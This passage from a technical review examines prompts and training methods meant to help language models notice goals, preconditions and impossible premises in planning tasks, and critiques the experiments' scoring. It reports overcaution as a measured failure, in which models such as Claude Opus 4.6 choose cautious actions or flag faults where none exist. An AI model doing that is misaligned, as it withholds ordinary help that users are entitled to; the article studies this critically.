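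Jo also didn't give Sonnet 4.6 the question on its own. The newer model might have answered correctly without STAR, in which case the 100% is little evidence about the format. The results do still show that a prompt that works alone can fail completely among other instructions, so people should test it in the prompt they actually use.

### Deciding whether to answer at all

Sometimes the condition a model overlooks makes the request impossible. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students. In one question, a classifier has 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on balanced data, and the task is to find its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

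These figures can't all be true. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, 85% recall means 85 correct detections, and 90% precision implies about nine false alarms. The classifier is right in 85 + 91 = 176 of 200 cases, so its accuracy must be 88%. GPT-4 calculated an F1 score of 0.874 without pointing this out. When asked whether the question had a problem, it explained that the figures were inconsistent.

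Ahn and colleagues tested four models in three ways. They asked the question as it stood, added a note telling the model to say so if a fault prevented a valid answer, or asked directly whether the question had a fault. The table gives the percentage of faulty questions that each model recognised as faulty:

| Model | Question only | With the note | Asked about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |
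| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |

The gap is 84 points for Qwen. But every question in the test is faulty, so a model that always reported a fault would score 100%. Ahn and colleagues don't say how often the models reported faults in sound questions, and such false alarms can be common, as the SafetyALFRED judges showed.

The scoring is also strict. One question asks how many bits represent a hexadecimal digit and offers the options 1, 2 and 8. A model answered "4", which is correct, but Ahn and colleagues list this as an error because the model didn't point out that none of the options was right. The real gap is probably smaller than 84 points, though still large.

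#### Training a model to choose first

Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen to choose between two tasks before writing anything else. The model starts each response with a marker that means either "diagnose the question" or "answer it", then does that task. They call this "task-level" autoregressive reasoning, in which the choice of task comes first and is part of the input for the rest of the response.

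Ahn and colleagues used prompts only to prepare the training data. For each of about 14,400 faulty questions, they used one prompt to get an ordinary answer from Qwen and another to get a diagnosis. They put the matching marker in front of each response and trained Qwen on both. After training, the user asks the question with no hint about faults.

In ordinary training, the marker would have little influence, because it is one token among perhaps 200. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave the marker as much weight as the rest of the response put together:

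*L* = *L*(marker) + average of *L* over the other tokens,

where *L* is the usual penalty for predicting a token badly. They also multiplied the penalty for ordinary answers by 0.6, so that diagnoses counted for more.

The trained model recognised 67.8% of the faulty questions without a hint, up from 10.8%. Its score fell by about one point on one standard reasoning test and by 0.2 points on another. Since all the training text came from Qwen itself, the improvement can't be due to facts from a stronger model. A version trained on GPT's outputs reached only 42.7%.

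This looks like a strong case of drawing out existing knowledge, but there is a gap in the design. All the training questions are faulty, and each appears with both markers, so nothing in the data teaches the model *when* to answer normally. If *p* is the probability of the diagnosis marker, the weighted penalty for the marker is

−log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 1/1.6 = 62.5%, whatever the question says. A model could minimise it by choosing the marker at random in that proportion.

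In practice the choice was better than random. The version trained on GPT's outputs chose to diagnose 54% of the students' faulty questions, but only 32% and 20% of the sound questions in the two standard tests. Those tests look very different from the students' questions, however, so the model may partly have learned to object to a certain style of question. Testing it on sound questions from the same students would show whether it had.

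The response also did not always match the marker. On the faulty questions, the two disagreed 27.5% of the time. On one of the standard tests, every time the model chose to diagnose, it gave an ordinary answer instead. This was harmless, but it again shows that a model can write down a decision and not follow it.

#### Asking for the same check in a prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it to check the request first. Wu and colleagues tried this on their 1,145 impossible tasks. In one task, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel, and the user wants to know the number of trips and the cost. The right response is to point out that the sand would run out of the funnel instead of doing the calculation.

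The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each model did this, depending on the instruction before the task:

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the real-world requirements; if not, say so and stop | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| First give a one-sentence verdict (feasible or infeasible), then explain and stop, or continue | 43.8 | 32.1 |
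| Read critically, because the question may contain a hidden impossible premise | 47.8 | 34.7 |

All three instructions helped a lot. The one-sentence verdict helped least, even though the models almost always noticed the problem. With the verdict, the share of responses that did the task without raising any objection fell to 0.2% for GLM-5.1 and 1.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the remaining failures must have been responses that mentioned the problem and did the task anyway, so the verdict raised *w* much more than *f*.

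Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format led to cursory verdicts that the models didn't use in the rest of the response. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the mismatched markers in Ahn and colleagues' model. The open check specifies what to examine, so the model has to consider the funnel before it can respond.

As in the other experiments, only one kind of answer could be right. Wu and colleagues tested these instructions only on impossible tasks, so the table doesn't show how often the models would refuse to plan a feasible delivery of sand.

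### When a model already reasons

Reasoning models do much of this without a special prompt. They write their chain of thought before the answer, so a goal or condition stated there can influence what they recommend. This is probably part of why reasoning narrowed the gap in the grid world and, for some models, in tool use.

Telling such a model to think step by step is mostly redundant. Li and colleagues added this instruction to 100 pairs of questions for four models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Selectivity, which is 1 for a perfect model, rose or fell by at most 0.013, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

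A more specific instruction may still be useful, because a long chain of thought doesn't always include the condition that matters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, avoided only 23.8% of the traps set by Wu and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models they tested, avoided 54.8%. These rates are lower than in everyday use, because they kept versions of each task that had fooled strong models, including these two. But the results show that reasoning models can start calculating before checking whether the task makes sense.

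An added prompt is most likely to help when the model's reasoning is off or set to low effort, when other instructions require a short or immediate answer, or when the model repeatedly misses the same kind of condition. It is probably redundant if the model reasons by default and the request already states every precondition, as a PDDL file does.

Running the task several times without the prompt is the easiest way to find out whether the prompt is needed. If the model already states the goal correctly and follows it, the extra lines only slow the response. In Jo's first experiment, STAR and the role together raised the median response time by 69%.

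### A template for planning tasks

The following template combines the parts that these experiments support best. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Line in the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| **Goal:** Say what must be true at the end. Name each object that matters and where it has to be. | Makes the car, and not the person, the subject of the goal, as in Jo's successful trials |
| **Start:** List what is true now. Mark anything you are assuming. | Gives the starting world state and exposes guesses, such as that the car is at home |
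| **Check:** Can these tools and conditions achieve the goal? If not, explain why and stop. | Catches impossible requests before the model starts to plan |
| **Steps:** For each step, give what must be true before it and what it changes. | Brings out preconditions and effects |
| **Repair:** If a step needs something that is not yet true, add or move a step. | Lets the model act on the conditions it has listed |
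| **Relevance:** Ignore any condition that does not affect this goal. | Guards against over-activation, such as driving to buy a voucher |
| **Plan:** Now write the final plan. | Keeps the answer after the reasoning |

For the pasta recipe that omits the boiling step, the model should write under "Steps" that the water must be boiling before the pasta goes in, and that putting the pot on the burner leaves the water cold. Under "Repair", it should find that this condition isn't met and add a step to turn on the burner and wait for the water to boil. When Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check preconditions and rewrite faulty plans, many more of its block-stacking plans became valid.

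The "Relevance" line is the most speculative, because none of these experiments tested an instruction like it. For a reasoning model, the "Goal" and "Check" lines may be enough, since the model will probably work through the steps anyway. Any instruction to answer first, or to keep the whole response under a few dozen words, is also worth removing from a longer prompt. A user who wants a short answer can ask for a short final plan without limiting the length of the lines before it.

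## Prompts that add rules, examples or corrections

When a prompt asks for the goal or the preconditions, the model has to supply them itself. Many planning prompts also include the rules, solved examples, or a report of what went wrong in the last attempt. These additions may remind the model of something it already knew or tell it something new. Only reminders narrow a knowing-doing gap, but both can raise the score, so we can't tell from a higher score alone whether the gap narrowed.

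It is sometimes clear whether a prompt gives a model new information or reminds it of something it already knows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have known that Sarah's car was in her driveway until Jo told it. When a SafetyALFRED robot received a report from a second copy of the same model, the report could only remind it of what it already knew. But if a cooking prompt says that an induction hob heats only magnetic pans, this is new information for some models and a reminder for others.

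### Telling the two apart

It helps here to ask the model for the rule in a separate conversation and to compare the rule's effect with that of neutral text of the same length. Both checks come from earlier experiments.

Suppose a model writes 40 bad plans, each of which breaks one rule. The experimenter asks about every rule separately, then has the model write each plan again, once with the rule in the prompt and once with neutral text:

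| | Bad plans | Repaired with the rule | Repaired with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stated the rule when asked | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Model did not state the rule | 10 | 8 | 2 |

With the rule added to the prompt, the model repaired 32 plans, but eight of these repairs are probably due to the second attempt or the longer prompt. Of the other 24, 18 involved rules that the model had stated when asked, so the prompt only reminded it of them. The remaining six came from telling the model something new. The model could also have repaired 32 plans if it had stated none of the rules when asked, and then none of the repairs would have come from reminders.

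ReAct is a popular way of prompting agents with solved examples that include thoughts between the actions, such as a note that the agent has found a spray bottle and should now pick it up. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced these thoughts with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. In a text game about household chores, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, while the rates for two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four points. For these models, the content of the thoughts doesn't seem to have been what helped.

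Claude Opus, however, fell from 56.6% to 30%, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the content hardly matters. The percentages for GPT-4 and Claude Opus seem to be based on only 30 tasks, so both changes are uncertain.

### Task-Method-Knowledge prompting

One of the largest improvements that anyone has reported for a planning prompt comes from Goh, Kos and Goel (2026), in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*. They used Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK), a format that researchers originally developed so that software agents could describe their own workings. The *task* part gives goals and the conditions before and after each one, the *method* part gives the procedure for reaching each goal, and the *knowledge* part defines the objects and relations. In Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks, the entries for picking up a block look roughly like this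 (the real prompt uses JSON, a format for structured data):

```
TASK        PickUpBlock
  given       hand empty; block clear; block on table
  makes       holding block; hand not empty; block not on table
  mechanism   PickUpBlockMechanism

METHOD      PickUpBlockMechanism
  requires    hand empty; block clear; block on table
  provides    holding block; hand not empty; block not on table
  process     remove "on table", add "holding", update the hand

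KNOWLEDGE
  clear       nothing is on top of the block
  holding     links the hand to the block in it
```

Goh and colleagues used three versions of the same problems, with ordinary names, misleading names ("attack" for picking up a block), or random strings such as "1jpkithdyjmlikck". In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best model without reasoning training solved 62.6% of the problems with ordinary names, but no such model reached 5% with misleading ones.

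These are the percentages of problems solved with the usual plain-text prompt and with TMK:

| Model | Ordinary names: plain → TMK | Misleading names: plain → TMK | Random names: plain → TMK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 → 39.7 | 0 → 3.8 | 0 → 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
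| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |

TMK improved o1 the most, from 31.5% to 97.3%. It helped ordinary models by at most ten points, and GPT-5 had little room to improve.

#### Does the prompt supply the rules?

The TMK prompt and the plain-text prompt it replaced both supply all the rules of the domain, including what each action requires and changes. Goh and colleagues therefore didn't compare a model that had the rules with one that lacked them.

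When actions have random names such as "1jpkithdyjmlikck", a model can learn their rules only from the prompt. The largest improvement came on these problems, where the model had no stored knowledge about the named actions to draw out, so at most TMK helped o1 use rules that it had just read.

With ordinary names, the models may have used some knowledge of their own. The TMK entry for unstacking a block includes the result that the arm is holding the block, but not that the hand is no longer empty. It has only the phrase "update states". A model that followed the entry literally could have the arm pick up a second block while still holding the first. A validator would reject such a plan, so o1 must rarely have written one. It may have used its own knowledge that a hand holding a block isn't empty, or it may have followed the solved example in the prompt.

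#### Why might the format help?

Goh and colleagues suggest that JSON resembles program code, where any string can name anything, and that it shifts the model from relying on linguistic habits to manipulating symbols formally. Their main evidence is that o1 did better with misleading names than with random ones when the prompt was plain text, but worse when it used TMK. They argue that if TMK only added context, o1 should have improved by a similar amount on all three versions.

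This argument is weak because o1 was already close to 100% with ordinary names, and because misleading words still mislead in JSON. The scoring may also have contributed to the reversal. For the random-name problems, Goh and colleagues changed the program that reads the answers so that it would accept extra words and symbols. It is unclear from the paper whether they also rescored the answers that got 31.5%. If they didn't, some of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, which would have raised the random-name scores in particular.

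The TMK prompt also includes an instruction to follow the rules strictly and use only legal moves, which the plain prompt lacks. A fairer comparison would include this instruction in both prompts and mark all answers the same way. It would also test a plain-text prompt with each rule stated twice, as in the TMK prompt. When the puzzle uses random names, the JSON would have to leave out English descriptions such as "pick up a block", because these would translate the puzzle back into a familiar one.

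### Examples that correct one step

In localised in-context learning, Kumar and Cohen add a short example for each place where the model went wrong. Ordinary solved examples, by contrast, consist mostly of steps that the model would have got right anyway.

The model first writes its plan as the printed record of an imaginary program. The prompt describes the program's functions, such as one that lists the legal moves from a given square, but leaves out their code, so the model must predict what each function would return. A simulator then replays the model's moves on a training problem and stops at the first illegal one. In the notation used for the pasta recipe, this is the move *a*ᵢ with the smallest *i* for which pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊈ *s*ᵢ₋₁. Later errors don't count, because an illegal move leaves the state undefined.

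If the first illegal move was to go east from square (3, 4) into a wall, the simulator supplies the correct list of moves for that square, and this example goes into the prompt:

```
>>> get_applicable_actions((3, 4))
['move_north', 'move_south']
```

Kumar and Cohen repeat this for up to 60 training problems in most of their experiments, then leave the prompt unchanged. On new problems, the model plans in a single attempt, without help from the simulator. In every domain except Blocksworld, they also add a correction for the first legal move that isn't on a shortest route to the goal.

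The table gives the percentage of 100 new problems for which DeepSeek V3 wrote a legal plan that reached the goal. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The prompt included a map in every task except Blocksworld.

| Task | Ordinary solved examples | Program format, no corrections | Program format, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 8 × 8 | 9 | 33 | 89 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 4 | 16 | 21 |
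| Sokoban layout, no boxes | 10 | 17 | 49 |
| Sokoban, one box | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 32 | 48 | 66 |

In the two-room task, about 2,000 characters of corrections worked far better than 20,000 characters of ordinary examples. But comparing the first and last columns overstates how much the corrections helped, because the program format alone often helped. In Blocksworld, the prompt with the program format also described a strategy of unstacking everything and then rebuilding from the bottom.

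Corrections can help a model plan legal moves without helping it much to find a route to the goal. In the maze, they raised the share of legal plans from 20% to 40%, but the share of successful plans rose by only five percentage points.

#### Were the corrections reminders?

A correction contains nothing that the model couldn't have read from the map when the prompt includes one. Without a map, the model has to work out where the walls are from the corrections. The 10 × 10 maze problems all have the same walls and differ only in their start and goal squares, so a correction from a training problem also describes part of the maze used in the test.

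In another experiment that supports this, Kumar and Cohen gave Claude Haiku 4.5 either corrections for its own first errors or correct examples for randomly chosen squares. Without a map, it succeeded in 30% of the mazes with the corrections and 8% with the random examples. With a map, which already showed the walls, the figures were 57% and 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. The random examples may have helped the model read the map, which is closer to drawing out an ability than to supplying facts.

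The program format could also show whether a model fails to use something it has worked out, because the model lists the legal moves from a square before it chooses one. If it then makes an illegal move east, it has either failed to use its own list, which correctly left out "east", or misread the map and listed "east" as legal. Kumar and Cohen's program compares the chosen move only with the simulator's list, so their results don't separate these two errors.

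This method doesn't require the program format. When Kumar and Cohen wrote the corrections as plain English notes and included the map, Haiku's success rate rose from roughly 20% to 60%. But the method does require a person or program that can supply the right answer for each correction. Haiku succeeded in 55% of the mazes when the simulator supplied the corrections, but in only 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

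### Telling a planner which precondition failed

Another approach is to ask the model for a repair when a step fails. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) did this with models from the GPT-3 era. The model proposes one step at a time, and a second program matches the step to the closest action the robot can perform. If one of the action's preconditions doesn't hold, the model gets a message about the failure and proposes a step to fix it. For example, a robot that is lying down has to stand up before it can walk. The model receives no list of preconditions, so it has to work out the remedy itself.

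The headline result is that human raters judged 49.63% of CAPE's plans correct in VirtualHome, a simulated household, compared with 28.89% for SayCan. SayCan is an earlier system that chooses each action by combining how likely the language model thinks it is with whether the robot can do it at that moment. But SayCan is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the corrections, because the same planner without any corrections already scored 38.15%. Raman and colleagues also tried messages with different amounts of detail, in VirtualHome and on a real four-legged robot:

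| What happens after a failed step | Correct plans, VirtualHome (%) | Correct plans, real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.2 | 16.7 |
| The system tries the model's other suggestions | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Message says only "Task Failed" | 41.1 | 18.3 |
| Message names the failed action and object | 42.2 | 20.0 |
| Message names the violated precondition | 42.6 | 31.7 |
| Same, with three solved corrections | 47.0 | 45.0 |
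| Same, with a better way of matching steps to actions | 49.6 | 50.0 |

In VirtualHome, naming the precondition scored only 1.5 points higher than a bare "Task Failed" message. (That is a difference of four ratings if there were 270 in total, which would fit the percentages.) The bare message contained no facts about the household, yet it raised the share of plans that could run to the end from 72.5% to 97.6%. Trying other suggestions raised it only to 76.4%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. The model seems to have known enough about everyday actions to guess what was wrong once it was told that the task had failed.

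With the bare message, about 25% more of the plans ran to the end but only 3% more were correct, so most of the bad plans must have had other faults.

Naming the precondition helped more on the real robot, where it raised the score from 18.3% to 31.7%. One likely reason is that some of the preconditions were specific to this robot. For example, it has only one arm, so it has to put one object down before it can pick up another, which is information the model couldn't have had. The same message can therefore be mostly a reminder in a simulated kitchen but new information on a particular robot. However, the robot results cover only 12 combinations of task and room.

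### What the model and the checker each contribute

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the robot moves. Its checker uses a graph of rooms, objects and relations, such as "the potato is in the fridge", and the preconditions and effects of nine basic actions. It applies the plan's actions to the graph one at a time and stops at the first violation.

If the remedy follows directly from the rules, the program edits the plan itself. When the robot tries to grasp something out of reach, the program inserts a step to go to it. When the object is in a closed fridge, it inserts steps to go to the fridge and open it. It also adds steps to close containers that the plan left open. The language model receives a structured report of the violation and writes a new plan only if the rules give no direct remedy.

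The model supplies the general procedure, such as washing a plate by putting it in the dishwasher and running it. Wang and colleagues compared GAVEL with a planner that works only from differences between the current graph and the goal graph. This planner completed 60.2% of 500 instructions and failed all 199 that required an appliance to cook, wash or dry something.

That doesn't prove that a language model is necessary. A conventional planner could presumably find the dishwasher too by searching the checker's rules, which include the effects of running appliances, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one. The planner would still need a language model to turn the instruction into a formal goal, as a small one does in GAVEL.

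They did test the two kinds of repair separately. These are the success rates on 100 simulated household tasks that take about 12 actions each:

| Who repairs the violations | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21.8 | 41.2 |
| The language model, using the checker's reports | 55.4 | 76.4 |
| The program, by editing the plan | 67.7 | 76.2 |
| The program first, then the language model | 88.8 | 91.8 |

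Only the second row measures the effect of a prompt. The models already had the definitions of the actions, so the reports mostly told them which step broke a rule they had been given. The improvement was large, but extra attempts could explain much of it, because no model was tested on trying again without a report. If every task were equally hard for Qwen3-4B, five fresh attempts would produce at least one good plan for 1 − (1 − 0.218)⁵ ≈ 71% of the tasks, which is more than it achieved with the reports. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower.

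Stronger models also did far better with the checker. On 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 38.6% to 99.4%. Their average planning times hardly changed (GPT-5.6 Sol took 16.5 seconds with and without GAVEL), so they can rarely have written a second plan, and the program must have made almost all the repairs.

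GPT-5.6 Sol surely knows that a robot has to reach an object before it can grasp it. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models about the rules, and they don't break down the two large models' errors. Some failures may have come from requirements that people don't always follow, such as closing every container afterwards. Whatever caused the failures, the near-perfect scores aren't evidence that the models used more of what they knew, because a program corrected their plans.

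## How to test whether a prompt closes the gap

A prompt can also raise a model's score by making the model more cautious in general. If someone adds "think about what could go wrong" to the car wash question, the model may start to recommend driving for every errand. On a test where driving is always right, its score would rise even if the prompt hadn't closed the gap.

These invented figures show how often a model says "drive" when the errand is to have the car washed, and when it is to buy a gift voucher at the same place:

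| | Wash the car | Buy a voucher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Prompt A | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Prompt B | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Both prompts raise the score on the car wash question by 30 points. But with prompt A, the share of answers that choose driving also rises by 30 points when the errand is to buy a voucher, so the model is no better at telling the two errands apart. Only prompt B makes the model respond more to the constraint.

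### Scoring both versions of a question

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues give this comparison a precise form. Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies (the *active* version of the question). Let *p*_R be the probability that it chooses the same action in a version with the constraint *removed*. Selectivity is then

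*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R.

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always drives scores 0, and so does one that always walks or tosses a coin. To put selectivity on the same scale as ordinary accuracy, average the shares of right answers to the two versions:

balanced accuracy = (*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2.

A test that includes only active questions reports *p*_A. The difference between that score and balanced accuracy is

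*p*_A − (1 + *S*) / 2 = (*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)) / 2,

which is half the difference between how often the model applies an absent constraint and how often it misses a real one. One-sided scoring therefore flatters a model that makes the first error more often, and is too harsh on one that makes the second more often.

For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues measured a *p*_A of 0.92 and a *p*_R of 0.31. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is 1.61 / 2 ≈ 0.80. A test that measured only *p*_A would put its accuracy at 92%, about 11 points too high.

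Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a voucher wastes a little fuel, but leaving a stove on can burn down a kitchen. Someone who mainly wants to prevent fires might accept a prompt that lowers selectivity if it also raises *p*_A, so it helps to report both rates along with *S*.

### One hundred pairs that differ by a detail

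Li and colleagues built a set of question pairs called CORE-100 for this purpose. In one pair, one version involves a couch too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes that constraint and reverses the better choice. The two versions of a question differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, so little besides the constraint could change a model's answer.

A language model worded the scenarios, and people decided which pairs to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair was kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the best action for each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred pairs passed. Li and colleagues then asked each of ten models every question seven times, with a choice between two actions.

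| | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so a test that counted only missed constraints would have overstated their performance. It would also have ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first because it never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth by selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious action even when nothing called for it.

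Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. This comparison favours the humans, because their own ratings determined which pairs to keep and excluded scenarios they disagreed on. For three of the nine (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the 95% interval includes the raters' score. The other six were clearly less selective.

Most of the missed constraints required an object to be present at the destination, as in the car wash case. This was one of five groups into which Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios. The others involve a means that can't do the job, an unmet precondition, a service that the place doesn't offer, or a missed step or time window. Across all models, *p*_A was 0.73 for the presence group and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the others.

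GPT-5.4 is an extreme case. It chose the required action in 47% of its answers to the presence questions and almost every time in the other four groups, so nearly all its misses were of the car wash type. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right. The presence group has only 16 scenarios, and Li and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance, but a 25-point gap is too large to dismiss.

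A model that had only memorised the answer "drive" from the viral question would have a higher *p*_A. But it would probably also answer "drive" when the errand is to buy the voucher, which would raise *p*_R and leave its selectivity about the same.

### Three prompts on four models

Li and colleagues then used CORE-100 to test prompts on four of the models. They put one of three instructions in front of each question: think step by step, list the conditions that must be true for the goal, or break the goal down into steps or resources. They preregistered the comparisons, writing down the analysis before seeing the results.

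They also tried a fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable and to ask whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They kept this one out of the main analysis because it comes close to telling the model what the test is about. The table shows the change in selectivity:

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
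|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

Six of the 12 preregistered changes were negative. Even if no prompt has any effect, 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Li and colleagues corrected for this, and only the 0.041 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity from breaking down the goal remained significant. The next two strongest results before correction were both decreases.

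The fourth instruction did the most harm. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because *p*_R rose by 0.31, while *p*_A barely moved. After imagining that something was missing, the model often answered as if it really were. A test that measured only *p*_A would not have detected this harm.

#### How far the trial reaches

These results are a good reason to distrust a prompt supported only by a one-sided score, but they are weaker evidence that listing conditions doesn't work. CORE-100 requires the model to put its choice, A or B, on the first line of its response. A model that follows this format lists the conditions too late to influence its choice, unless it reasoned before responding. The trial may therefore have kept the model from using the list to choose, which is how such prompts should help.

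The format can't explain everything. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both reason before they respond, and breaking down the goal made GPT-OSS-120B miss more constraints (its *p*_A fell by 0.054).

Some models also had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a perfect *p*_A, so a prompt could help it only by lowering *p*_R. Llama 4 Scout, the least selective of the ten models, was not in the trial. GPT-5.4 did have room to improve, since it failed the presence questions more than half the time, but each of the three prompts raised its overall *p*_A by only 0.004.

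Li and colleagues tried one wording of each instruction, and each question offered only two actions. A prompt that doesn't improve a choice between walking and driving might help with a twenty-step recipe, where the model has many more conditions to track.

### The same prompt on an older benchmark

Li and colleagues had earlier tested the instruction to list conditions on their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 questions. The Li and colleagues project page for that version of the work calls it a "zero-cost fix" worth six to nine points on weaker models. HOB counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all ten tries. These are the percentages without and with the instruction:

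| Model | All 500 questions | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

The total for Llama 4 Scout is misleading. The prompt was supposed to help models notice constraints, but Llama noticed fewer of them. Its total rose because it did much better on questions without a constraint.

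Paired scoring alone does not erase these gains, although Li and colleagues conclude in the revised paper of September 2026 that apparent fixes largely vanish under it. GPT-5.4 improved by 10.6 points on questions with a constraint and by 12.1 points on those without, so it had not simply become more cautious. Even for Llama, the average of the two scores rose by about ten points. The contradiction is between the results on HOB and CORE-100, and as Li and colleagues say, the two differ in too many ways to attribute it to any one difference.

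HOB's pairs are less closely matched than CORE-100's. Only four of the 100 that Li and colleagues checked met the CORE-100 standard. In one pair, the active version is about washing a car before a road trip, and the removed version is about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. HOB also let models answer freely, so a model could list the conditions before it chose. If that made the difference, the prompt does work when the answer comes last. Running CORE-100 again with the answer on the last line would be an easy way to check.

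### A judge that knows the constraint

Researchers often use another language model to mark free-form answers. Li and colleagues tested how much this judge's instructions matter. They had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers from CORE-100 for which they already knew the model's choice. One set of instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other also described the constraint from the active version, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", even when the question was the version without that constraint.

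With the plain instructions, the judge graded all 480 answers correctly. When it also had the description, it still graded all 360 answers to questions where the constraint applied correctly, but only 25 of the other 120. Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, and the judge marked 95 of them wrong.

With such a judge, *p*_R would appear to be 119/120, or 99%, when the true figure was 24/120, or 20%. The judge applied the constraint where it didn't exist, the same error the test was meant to detect in the models. HOB's own judge did not have exactly this flaw, because it was told when the constraint no longer applied. But human markers still agreed with it less often on those questions (75–87%) than on the others (89–97%).

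### Agents with a validator behind them

A validator avoids this problem. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* used one to compare six prompting methods and three designs for agents, which carry out their actions one at a time. Four models attempted 50 tasks with each method. Ten tasks were impossible. For the other 40, the shortest valid plan had 2 to 63 actions, although the paper's conclusion gives the range as 2 to 30.

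The table shows the average share of the 40 possible tasks that the four models solved. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Method | What it adds | Tokens per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 1,500 | 35.0% |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning before the plan | 4,300 | 47.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A sketch of subgoals first | 2,900 | 45.0% |
| Step-Back | A list of constraints first | 3,000 | 38.8% |
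| Self-Refine | Rounds of criticism and revision | 7,100 | 34.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | A search through partial plans | 32,300 | 27.5% |
| ReAct agent | A thought before each action | 25,600 | 23.1% |
| Reflexion agent | ReAct with notes on past errors | 28,700 | 20.6% |
| Critic agent | ReAct with a review of each action | 45,100 | 19.4% |

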